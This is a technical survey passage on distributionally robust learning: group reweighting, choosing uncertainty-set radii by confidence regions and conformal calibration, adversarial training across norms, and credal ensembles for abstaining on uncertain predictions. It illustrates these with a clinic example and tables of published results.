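Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that divergence balls can fail to make classifiers more robust. A classifier's error on each patient is either 0 or 1, so the worst reweighting shifts weight from correctly classified patients to misclassified ones, and the resulting error rate depends only on how many patients the model gets wrong. The model with the lowest ordinary error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate, unless the worst case is already 100% for every model.

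For example, suppose 10% of the clinic's patients come from a rural hospital. Model A misclassifies all of them and nobody else, so its error rate is 10%. Model B misclassifies 12% of the patients from each hospital. If no patient's weight can exceed 2.5 times its usual value, the worst-case error rates are 25% for A and 30% for B. Reweighting individual patients therefore still favours A, even though A misclassifies every rural patient.

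In practice, training uses a smooth loss such as the logistic loss, so the argument does not apply directly. Hu and colleagues show that the reweighted problem behaves like ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives large losses more influence. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, training with the steeper loss still leads to the more likely label for each input, as ordinary training does. A less flexible model may learn a different decision boundary, but the steeper loss may mainly make it more sensitive to outliers. In regression, by contrast, the modeller usually cares about the same loss that training minimises, so reweighting can provide real protection.

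Their remedy is to reweight whole groups of examples, such as classes, and leave the make-up of each group unchanged. For a small χ² ball, the worst-case error is then the ordinary error plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the error rates across groups. The standard deviation term penalises model A for its failure at the rural hospital.

The comparison used linear models on eight datasets. The table shows error rates for four of the datasets, first with the original mix of classes and then with the worst mix in a divergence ball.

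| Dataset | Original mix: ordinary | Examples reweighted | Classes reweighted | Worst mix: ordinary | Examples reweighted | Classes reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter recognition | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Phishing websites | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Satellite images | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

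Reweighting classes reduced the error under the worst mix on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, the satellite images, it did not reduce that error, and it raised the error under the original mix by 7 percentage points. Reweighting individual examples did worse than ordinary training under the worst mix on five datasets and better on two. The test favoured class reweighting because Hu and colleagues evaluated the models with the same kind of shift and the same radius that they had used in training.

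### Mixtures of known groups

Group DRO allows any mix of the known groups, including a population that consists of only one. The average loss of a mixture never exceeds that of its worst group, so the problem becomes

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss in g ]

If this is too cautious, a modeller can limit how far the mix may move from the training proportions. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports accuracy under several such limits for a method that rescales a trained classifier's predictions.

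The best-known test of group DRO is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it so that the background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can reach high average accuracy by relying on the background and still fail on this group.

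Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) keeps a weight for each group, increases it when the group's loss is high, and scales the group's contribution to each network update by that weight. This added less than 5% to the running time. But with standard settings, large networks fitted nearly every training image, leaving the method almost no loss to reduce in any group. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photos, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO.

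Group DRO outperformed ordinary training on Waterbirds when Sagawa and colleagues used much stronger regularisation. They raised the penalty coefficient from 0.0001 to 1, so the network could no longer fit all the training data and had to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. Ordinary training then did poorly on the rare group, and its worst-group accuracy was 21.3%, against 84.6% for group DRO. Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

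The next table compares the methods after further tuning. Rebalancing means drawing training examples from each group equally often. MultiNLI is a language task in which words such as "never" wrongly suggest that two sentences contradict each other.

| Dataset | Average accuracy: ordinary | Rebalanced | Group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Rebalanced | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
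| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5. Rebalancing alone achieved 24.3 points of that gain. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues later argued, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, that balancing classes or groups does as well as more elaborate methods and is easier to tune. Results on the two image datasets largely support this, but on MultiNLI rebalancing did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it gave the rarest group too much influence.

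Sagawa and colleagues also explain why fixed weights may not be enough. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the group DRO solution also minimizes a weighted average of the group losses for some choice of weights. But those weights depend on the solution, so finding them is no easier than solving the group DRO problem, and equal weights are only a guess. Without convexity, such weights may not exist, just as minimizing a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial loss can miss the best model under a constraint.

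Group DRO also depends on knowing which group each training example belongs to. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training reached 60% on the minority groups of Waterbirds, and group DRO with incomplete group labels did no better. A version that assumes the worst about the missing labels scored 21 percentage points higher than group DRO with incomplete labels, but 18 points below the 83% that group DRO achieved with every label.

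### Tests on changed populations

Even with complete labels, group DRO protects only against changes in the mix of groups. It assumes, for example, that waterbirds on land will be the same kinds of waterbird as before. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also allows for changes within each group. Changing the mix of species in the minority group of Waterbirds reduced the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods, while the paper's method remained accurate. PDE, which had been slightly ahead on the original images, fell by about 34.7%. A high score on the original Waterbirds test is therefore weak evidence that a method will cope with a different shift, even one with the same birds and backgrounds.

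Changes to individual entries matter more for surveys, where rewording a question can change the answers. In *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) assign a weight to each possible change to an integer or categorical answer and limit the total weight, much as a transport ball limits the total distance moved. On public datasets with known shifts, the largest gains over regularised, non-robust trees were 12.48% in worst-case accuracy and 4.85% in average accuracy. They report similar improvements when the settings of the uncertainty set were somewhat wrong.

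In all these tests, the researchers created the shift themselves and could match the ambiguity set to it. Results on naturally occurring shifts are less encouraging. WILDS, a benchmark from 2020, includes tissue images from different hospitals and satellite images from different years. Models trained in the ordinary way were substantially less accurate on the new populations, and existing robust methods, including group DRO, did not eliminate this loss. In TableShift (2023), which compared methods on tabular data such as health and financial records, robust methods could narrow the gap between familiar and new populations, but they lowered accuracy on the familiar one.

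## Choosing the size and shape of the uncertainty set

A robust guarantee holds only for errors inside the set the modeller chose. If the clinic allows for a bias of up to 2% and its instrument reads 7% high, its actual loss can exceed the worst case it calculated. If it allows for 50%, the safest model may ignore glucose, just as a large radius reduced all ten weights to zero on the diabetes data. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) give examples in which overly large sets lead electricity companies to build infrastructure they don't need and shops to overstock.

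### Knowledge of the instrument

The most direct way to set a radius is to find out how wrong the numbers can be. For weights rounded to one decimal place, the radius is 0.05. The glucose bias range of −6% to +7% comes from laboratories already measured, and a new laboratory may fall outside it. Suppose a range comes from 20 laboratories and the new one is a random draw from the same population. Its bias is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is the lowest or highest, and therefore outside the range, is 2 in 21, or about 10%.

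A reference sample shrinks this kind of uncertainty set, but enrolling more patients does not. If many errors are independent, the modeller can also use the Γ bound to limit how many reach their extremes together.

### Confidence regions

The clinic's 500 patients may also differ by chance from the population they came from. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) treats a Wasserstein ball around the training data as a confidence set, with a radius large enough that the ball contains the true distribution with at least a chosen probability. If it does, every model's worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on its true expected loss. The radius tends to zero as the sample grows.

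Unfortunately, it shrinks very slowly when there are many features. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives its order as

n^(−1/max(2, d))

where d is the dimension of the data. Ignoring constants, this is 0.54 for 500 patients and ten dimensions, whereas 1/√n is 0.045. To get from 0.54 to 0.045 at the slower rate, the clinic would need 500⁵ patients, or about 31 trillion. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that nobody can improve much on this rate if the ball has to contain the true distribution. In ten dimensions, most new patients are some distance from every recorded one, so turning the sample into the population means moving probability a long way.

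Bounding the loss requires a much smaller radius than containing the true distribution. For a linear model whose loss has slope at most K, the Wasserstein margin at radius δ is δK‖β‖∗, and it only has to cover the gap between the average loss on 500 patients and the true average. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, two standard errors of the average are 2 × 0.5/√500, or about 0.045. A radius of 0.045 is then enough for one fixed model with K‖β‖∗ = 1.

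Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all the candidate models at once. Gao proves that it does for a wide range of losses, with a radius of about 1/√n and an extra error term of order 1/n. Earlier proofs reached this rate only for special cases such as linear models, or only as the amount of data goes to infinity. Gao's proof requires transport inequalities to hold, but *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) reaches finite-sample bounds without them.

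All these radii cover only sampling error. Protecting against a changed population or against attacks requires a radius that stays fixed as n grows.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the radius from a model's errors on cases kept out of training. Suppose the clinic predicts how long each laser session will take and checks its predictions on 20 held-out sessions. The absolute errors, in minutes and in order of size, are

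1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22, 25, 29, 34, 52

To cover a new session with probability at least 1 − α, the clinic takes the k-th smallest of its n errors as the radius, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 90% coverage, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 18.9, so k is 19 and the radius is 34 minutes. If the model predicts 240 minutes, the uncertainty set runs from 206 to 274 minutes.

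If the new session comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. In 19 of those places it is no larger than the 19th-smallest held-out error, so the coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. The 18th-smallest error, 29 minutes, covers 90% of the held-out sessions but would cover a new one only 18/21 of the time, or 85.7%.

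The argument holds whatever the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, although a poor model will get a large radius. It requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with a held-out one would not change any probabilities. If the clinic buys a slower laser, for example, the old errors no longer give a valid radius.

With 20 errors, the clinic has to use the largest, 52 minutes, to get 95% coverage. For 99% coverage it would need the 21st smallest error, but it has only 20, so it would have to collect at least 99 in total.

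### Coverage on average and coverage for one patient

The 90.5% is an average over new sessions and over the possible sets of 20 held-out sessions. An unlucky set of 20 can give a radius that is too small. When the clinic uses the 19th of 20 errors, there is a 39% chance that the true coverage is below 90% and a 7% chance that it is below 80%. With 1,000 held-out errors, the true coverage would usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

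Coverage can also vary between kinds of patient. Suppose 80% of sessions are routine, and the set covers 98% of those but only 60% of the complicated ones. Overall coverage is still 90.4%, but a doctor with a complicated case should expect the set to be right only 60% of the time.

To deal with this, *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* uses Mondrian conformal sets, which calibrate a separate radius for each group. Each group then needs enough errors of its own. If only four of the 20 held-out sessions were complicated, setting the radius to the largest of their errors would guarantee just 4/5, or 80%, coverage for that group. The guarantee still applies only to the group as a whole, not to any particular patient in it.

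If a planner schedules two sessions and each session's set fails 9.5% of the time, both sets hold at least 81% of the time. But a session that ends 50 minutes early falls outside its set and does no harm, so the plan may succeed more often than both sets hold. If only overruns matter, the clinic can rank the signed errors instead and ignore sessions that end early.

### What cross-validation measures

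Gao notes that modellers often choose the radius by cross-validation. This is a sensible way to find a model that predicts well, but a radius chosen this way no longer describes how wrong the data may be.

Ridge regression with one feature shows what such a procedure responds to. Let the feature have an average square of 1, let the true weight be β and let the label noise have standard deviation σ. Ridge regression divides the least-squares weight by 1 + λ, and the expected squared error of the result is

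(β²λ² + σ²/n) / (1 + λ)²

The term β²λ² comes from shrinking the weight too much, and σ²/n comes from the limited sample. The total is smallest at λ = σ²/(nβ²), the value that cross-validation estimates. With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, this λ is 0.008 for 500 patients and 0.00008 for 50,000. Doubling the label noise σ quadruples this λ.

This formula does not include the size of the input errors, because β is the best weight for the readings as recorded. The left-out patients' readings contain the same kind of error, so extra protection against it would not improve the validation score.

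The radius in worst-case fitting acts much like the regularisation weight λ, so tuning it for validation accuracy turns robust fitting into a form of tuned regularisation. Suppose a clinic's cross-validation selects a radius equivalent to a 0.5% error in glucose, but another hospital's instrument could be off by 7%. The model may be excellent for the clinic's own patients, but the clinic has no worst-case guarantee for the other hospital's patients.

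The validation score can measure protection if the held-out data contain the errors that the model will face. The clinic could hold out whole hospitals, each with its own instrument, instead of random patients. But three hospitals would provide only three examples of instrument bias, however many patients each has.

### Errors that move together

Even a well-chosen radius gives poor protection if the set has the wrong shape. Suppose a model uses two glucose readings from the same meter, one before a meal and one after, and the meter adds the same unknown bias, up to 0.5, to both. The bias cancels in a model with weights (1, −1), which depends only on the change in glucose, but doubles in a model with weights (1, 1). A box that lets each reading be off by 0.5 separately gives a worst-case shift of 1 for both models, so it penalises the unaffected model as heavily as the affected one.

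An ellipsoidal uncertainty set can account for correlations between errors. If two errors each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and their correlation is 0.9, two standard deviations of the resulting shift in the prediction come to 0.22 for weights (1, −1) and 0.97 for weights (1, 1). But the modeller has to estimate the variances and covariances. There are 55 of them for ten features and 4.7 million for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

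### Perturbations outside the training set's ball

Researchers can measure how far protection extends beyond the assumed set by adversarially training a network against one kind of perturbation and testing it on another. In the simplest case, only the radius differs. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained each CIFAR-10 network at a single ℓ∞ radius and attacked it at several, using 20 steps of projected gradient ascent.

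| Radius in training | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 57.86% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 86.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 4/255 | 83.92% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 80.27% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

The network trained at 1/255 keeps some protection at 8/255, but less than half as much as the network trained at 8/255. Hou and Liu also trained a single network that takes the radius as an extra input, and it scored 87.46% at 1/255 and 45.16% at 8/255. Whoever uses this network has to guess the radius of an attack, but Hou and Liu report that the network still does well when the guess is wrong.

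Changing the norm can matter more than changing the radius. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that protecting a model against ℓ∞ attacks can be incompatible with protecting it against ℓ₁ attacks. In their example, one strong feature usually equals the label, which is −1 or +1, and many weak features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. If there are 10,000 weak features with means 0.02 from zero, their sum has a mean 200 on the label's side and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

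An ℓ∞ attack that moves every feature by 0.04 shifts this sum by 400 and usually reverses its sign, but hardly affects the strong feature. An ℓ₁ attack with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but shifts the sum by at most 2. A model that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the ℓ∞ attack, and one that relies on the sum resists only the ℓ₁ attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can have an average error rate below 50% across the two attacks, the same rate as always guessing one label.

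The results were less extreme on real photographs, where training against several kinds of perturbation usually added 5–10% to the error, compared with models each trained against a single kind. An uncertainty set that covers each kind separately may still leave the model vulnerable, because an attacker can do more damage by combining a slight rotation with small colour changes than by using either alone.

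More recent tests still find large gaps between norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and found that their worst-case accuracy over several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were weakest against ℓ₁ attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network trained against ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks together. On ImageNet-100, it classified 73.58% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 39.65% were classified correctly under all three attacks. On CIFAR-100, it classified 18.23% correctly under all three, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods.

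*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports more hopeful results. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks against ℓ∞ perturbations, then tested them on ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks and on 11 common corruptions such as blur and snow. The rank correlation between accuracies on different kinds of test averaged 0.795, so a network that did well on one usually did well on the others. This correlation helps a modeller choose between networks, but it does not measure how much accuracy each one loses, since the ranking would be the same if they all lost half. On two of the six datasets, however, the best network stayed above 80% accuracy on every kind of test.

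Computer-generated corruptions are only a stand-in for natural changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites earlier work that found only a weak correlation between robustness to the two, and later work that found a stronger link when the tests covered many kinds of corruption.

Many realistic changes do not fit in a small norm ball. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks not used in training. For the same problem, the paper *Position* (2024) suggests using generative models to learn realistic perturbations, including visible ones such as bad weather, and then training against them. The protection would depend on whether the generative model can produce the changes that occur in practice.

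### Sets built from a model's loss

Instead of assuming a shape, a modeller can learn one from data. In *From Data to Uncertainty Sets*, Bertsimas and Boucher (2025) start from the loss that the model was trained on. For a new case x with prediction f(x), their set is

U(x) = { y : loss(y, f(x)) ≤ ρ }

Absolute error gives an ℓ₁ ball around the prediction, and squared error gives an ℓ₂ ball. For classification, counting mistakes gives the set of labelings in which at most Γ predictions are wrong. If the model also predicts the variance of its errors, the set becomes an ellipsoid that is wider where the predicted variance is larger. The radius can be chosen by ranking held-out losses, as in the laser example, so a better model gets a smaller set. For squared error with independent outcomes, Bertsimas and Boucher also derive a tighter bound that falls roughly as exp(−ρ²/2).

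They tested the sets on synthetic data with small neural networks. In one test, an investor divides money among five assets whose returns depend on ten observed quantities and random noise. The baseline was a classical ellipsoid that ignores the observed quantities. The table shows the average radius needed to keep the chance of a violation below 10%, with 5,000 training examples.

| Uncertainty set | No noise | Noise up to 10% | Noise up to 100% |
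|---|---|---|---|
| Classical ellipsoid | 2.138 | 2.140 | 2.181 |
| Squared error | 0.014 | 0.287 | 2.448 |
| Squared error with predicted variance | 0.032 | 0.224 | 1.857 |

The classical set must cover all the variation in returns, while the learned sets cover only the part that the network failed to predict. The learned sets lose this advantage as noise increases or data become scarce. With 1,000 examples and 10% noise, the set with predicted variance needed a radius of 2.564, compared with 2.097 for the classical set. In one version of a route-planning test, the squared-error set needed a radius of 6.429, compared with 1.787 for the classical set. Radii are an imperfect measure here because the last row is in units of predicted standard deviations. Bertsimas and Boucher report that their sets led to better decisions in route planning even where the radii were larger.

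Another test by Bertsimas and Boucher has a weak baseline. A shop orders stock before knowing whether demand will be 1 unit or 10, with equal probability. With moderate noise and a 10% limit on violations, the learned set had an average regret of 9.8, against 22.6 for a set that does not use the observed quantities. But under the costs they list, that baseline does about as badly as always ordering 1 unit, and always ordering 10 would have an average regret of only 13.5.

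### Sets shaped by the decision

Chen and colleagues choose the shape that makes the final decision cheapest. Their set is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, around the prediction. Its size comes from the score

s = max over k of (wₖ·e + bₖ)

where e is the vector of prediction errors and each pair wₖ, bₖ describes one side. The method has two steps:

1. On one part of the data, find the sides that give the lowest worst-case cost, subject to the required coverage.
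2. On a separate part, keep the sides fixed and set the radius by the conformal rule.

The separate data matter because the sides found in step 1 fit the quirks of the errors used to choose them, so a radius calculated from those same errors tends to be too small for new cases. When Chen and colleagues skipped step 2, coverage fell below the 90% target in a synthetic test with four uncertain outcomes.

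For their test on real data, Chen and colleagues used the heating and cooling needs of buildings. The planner divides a fixed budget between heating and cooling, and pays a cost that depends on the two needs. They split the data at random 80 times, each time using 320 buildings to fit the predictor, 160 to learn the shape, 144 to set the radius and 144 for testing. Methods that do not learn a shape used both the shape and radius groups to set the radius.

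| Uncertainty set | Coverage | Area | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal box | 90.7% | 0.87 | 0.386 | 0.038 |
| Conformal ball | 90.5% | 0.88 | 0.339 | 0.076 |
| Balls around simulated outcomes | 90.6% | 0.44 | 0.302 | 0.050 |
| Best of 20 random polyhedra | 90.7% | 2.93 | 0.266 | 0.064 |
| Polyhedron learned for small area | 90.6% | 0.77 | 0.409 | 0.071 |
| Polyhedron learned for low cost | 90.0% | 1.15 | 0.236 | 0.056 |

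The polyhedron learned for low cost has a larger area than the ball, but its worst-case cost is about 30% lower. It can extend far in directions that hardly affect the cost while staying narrow in directions that raise it sharply. However, it was trained to reduce worst-case cost, and the plain box had lower regret. The learned set also took about 14 minutes to compute on average, while the box took less than a hundredth of a second.

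A set chosen this way can also leave out the most harmful outcomes. Suppose a decision's possible losses are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely. Among the sets that cover 90% of these outcomes, the one with the lowest worst-case loss leaves out the 10, so its worst-case loss is 9. It would still be 9 if the largest possible loss were 10,000 instead of 10.

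## Sets of models and predictions that admit ignorance

The clinic could keep several models that all fit its data well, instead of fitting one cautious model, and report how far their predictions differ for each patient. The choice of model hardly matters for a patient when the predictions agree, but when they disagree, the clinic can abstain from an automatic decision and ask a doctor.

### Three models and two classes

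A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions used to express incomplete knowledge. The simplest way to build one is to take the lowest probability Lₖ and the highest probability Uₖ that any of the models gives to each class k. The credal set is then

{ p : Lₖ ≤ pₖ ≤ Uₖ for every class k, and Σ pₖ = 1 }

Suppose three models estimate the probability of retinal damage for three patients.

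| Patient | Models' estimates | Interval for damage | Interval for no damage | More likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62, 0.70, 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.19 to 0.38 | damage |
| B | 0.35, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.65 | unsettled |
| C | 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.48 | damage, barely |

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the randomness within each distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, while the extent of the set represents epistemic uncertainty. All the models give Patient C a probability close to one half. Patient B's outcome might be fairly predictable, but the models differ on which outcome is more likely. The average estimate is 0.53 for both patients, so a system that reported only the average would not show the difference between them.

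Whether the clinic should abstain also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missed damage and a false alarm are equally bad, the clinic should predict damage when its probability is above 0.5. Patient B's interval contains 0.5, so the set of models doesn't determine which prediction to make. If missed damage is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.2. All three intervals are above 0.2, so the clinic can predict damage for patient B without choosing a single probability.

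If no doctor is available, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule still gives a prediction for patient B. Predicting damage is wrong with probability at most 0.65, and predicting no damage is wrong with probability at most 0.70. If both errors are equally bad, the rule selects damage.

### Training each model for a different population

The networks in an ordinary ensemble differ only because they start from different random values and see the data in a different order. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, wanted the disagreement to reflect doubt about the future population as well. Their method, CreDRO, has four steps:

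1. Assign each network its own share δ, with the shares evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1.
2. In each batch of training examples, calculate every loss and keep the share δ of examples with the highest losses.
3. Update the network to reduce the average loss on the examples kept.
4. For a new input, build the credal set from the lowest and highest probabilities that the networks give to each class.

With five networks and batches of 128, the networks train on the worst 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples in each batch, respectively. Steps 2 and 3 approximately minimise the conditional value at risk. Training with δ = 0.5 guards against a population in which hard examples are up to twice as common, while δ = 1 gives ordinary training.

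Nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers test these methods indirectly, for example by checking whether a network trained on one collection of images is less certain about images from another. Wang and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set. (Entropy is zero when one class is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely.) The scores below are the percentage chance that a random image from another collection receives a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 test image, so guessing would score 50. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing.

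| Training | Uncertainty from | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | averages over the networks | 94.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 |
| Ordinary | credal set | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 |
| Different shares | averages over the networks | 95.7 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 94.0 |
| Different shares (CreDRO) | credal set | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 96.4 |

CreDRO also scored 0.7 to 1.7 points above the best of the five other credal methods on these collections. The credal set contributes at least as much to its gain over an ordinary ensemble as the training does.

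It is less clear that the different shares explain the rest. The CreDRO network with δ = 1 uses the ordinary loss, yet it classified 95.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against about 94.2% for networks in the ordinary ensemble. Narrowing the range of shares also made little difference. With five networks and shares from 0.9 to 1, each network learned from at least 115 of the 128 examples in a batch, which is close to ordinary training. The score on SVHN was still 96.1, compared with 96.6 for the default shares and 93.8 for an ordinary ensemble with a credal set. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust to its settings, but it also suggests that some other difference between the training runs contributed.

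Like other methods that concentrate on high losses, CreDRO can be harmed by wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, the SVHN score of five CreDRO networks fell from 96.6 to 88.9. The score of the ordinary ensemble with a credal set fell further, from 93.8 to 83.7.

### Leaving the hardest images to a pathologist

In selective classification, the system refuses the inputs it is least certain about and classifies the rest. If its uncertainty estimates are useful, accuracy on the classified inputs rises as it refuses more. The area under the curve of accuracy against refusal rate summarises performance.

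Wang and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images in which the task is to detect tumours. They trained on 383,406 image tiles from three medical centres that used one make of scanner, and tested on 255,968 tiles from two centres with other makes. CreDRO had the largest area under the curve, ahead of an ordinary ensemble and of credal deep ensembles, an earlier method whose networks predict probability intervals directly. The accuracy of credal deep ensembles fell as they refused more images, because they were refusing images they were more likely to classify correctly. CreDRO was also more accurate before any refusals, but it still did best after an adjustment for this.

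Such a result depends partly on how one turns a set into a number. To isolate this effect, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, built two descriptions of uncertainty from the same networks' predictions, a credal set and a distribution that gave each network's prediction equal probability. They tried three measures for each description, on six types of network. The table shows four of these measures. The first column of scores gives the area under the selective-classification curve on Camelyon17 images from unfamiliar scanners, and the second uses the same SVHN test as above.

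| Description | Measure of uncertainty | Camelyon17 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | mutual information | 96.4 | 76.6 |
| Equal probabilities | distance from a central prediction | 96.8 | 81.7 |
| Credal set | entropy difference | 96.1 | 78.0 |
| Credal set | generalised Hartley | 96.8 | 83.0 |

The choice of measure mattered more than the choice between a set and a distribution. The generalised Hartley measure reflects how much probability the set leaves open between groups of classes. It did best on unfamiliar images, but it requires a calculation for every group, and 100 classes form about 10³⁰ groups.

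The entropy difference, which CreDRO uses in its tests on unfamiliar images, did poorly in most settings because it can be larger for the less uncertain prediction. In the clinic example, it is 0.26 bits for patient A and 0.12 bits for patient B, even though B's interval is almost twice as wide and the models disagree about B's class. For two classes, the width of the interval avoids this problem, and CreDRO used it on Camelyon17.

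### How much error a prediction can survive

Epistemic uncertainty is hardest to estimate when the population has changed, because the training data do not reflect the change. Instead of estimating this uncertainty, robustness quantification measures how much a model's parameters can change before a particular prediction changes. It treats predictions that stay the same under larger parameter changes as more reliable.

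Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this to models that estimate a joint probability P(c, f) for every class c and set of features f. Suppose a share ε of the model's distribution is wrong and could be anything. The worst error puts the whole share on the patient's features together with the runner-up class. If Δ is the leading class's advantage in joint probability, the prediction survives as long as (1 − ε)Δ is greater than ε, which gives a robustness of

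Δ / (1 + Δ)

Suppose the joint probability of a patient's features is 0.06 with damage and 0.02 without. The model gives a 75% chance of damage, and errors of up to 3.8% would not change the prediction. For a patient with an unusual combination of features, the joint probabilities might be 0.0006 and 0.0002. The chance of damage is again 75%, but an error of 0.04% can change the prediction.

This version perturbs the whole distribution at once. A local version separately perturbs each model parameter, such as the probability of high glucose among patients with damage, and finds the limit by numerical search.

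Detavernier and De Bock compared both versions with six uncertainty measures on 14 public datasets, again using the area under the selective-classification curve. They tested naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, and generative forests, which are related to decision trees. In the harder setting, they trained naive Bayes on only 50 examples and replaced each feature value in the training data with a wrong one 20% of the time.

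| Setting | Datasets where local robustness was best | Most wins by any other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 6 of 14 | 3 |
| Generative forests | 7 of 14 | 4 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 examples, 20% of feature values wrong | 9 of 14 | 4 |

This fits the idea that robustness helps most when uncertainty is hard to estimate. But robustness could also lose by a wide margin. On a heart-scan dataset in the harder setting, local robustness scored 91.3%, while the best uncertainty measure scored 95.5%. Global robustness won only once across the three settings.

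A prediction for a patient can be robust even when the outcome is close to a coin toss, so it makes sense to measure both robustness and uncertainty. Detavernier and De Bock ranked test cases by each measure, then combined the two ranks in a weighted average, with the weight chosen on the training data. For naive Bayes, combining local robustness with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty did at least as well as either alone on eight datasets, but strictly better on only four. Both model types are much simpler than an image network, and they leave larger models to future work.

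### Acting on a set of value estimates

Ignorance does more damage when a system chooses actions as well as making predictions. Offline reinforcement learning fits a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to a fixed record of past decisions. If the clinic's doctors rarely treated mild cases, the record contains little evidence about how treatment would affect them. The system must still estimate the value of each action, the total future reward it leads to. Like the food-aid planner, it will tend to choose actions whose value it overestimates.

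A common remedy, called SAC-N, trains N networks to estimate the values and uses the lowest estimate for each action. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is the worst case over a box, and replace the box with other uncertainty sets. If the policy π chooses action a with probability π(a), its worst-case value is

min over q in U of Σ π(a) q(a)

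where q lists the values of all the actions in the current situation. The system uses this worst case twice, to update its value estimates and to choose a better policy.

A box lets each value vary independently within its range, so it ignores how the errors are related, as it does with two readings from the same glucose meter. Suppose one network estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 2, and another estimates them as 2 and 10. A policy that chooses each action half the time is worth 6 under either network's estimates. The box also allows both values to be 2, so the policy's worst-case value over the box is 2. Its worst-case value is 6 over the convex hull, which contains only the networks' estimates and their weighted averages.

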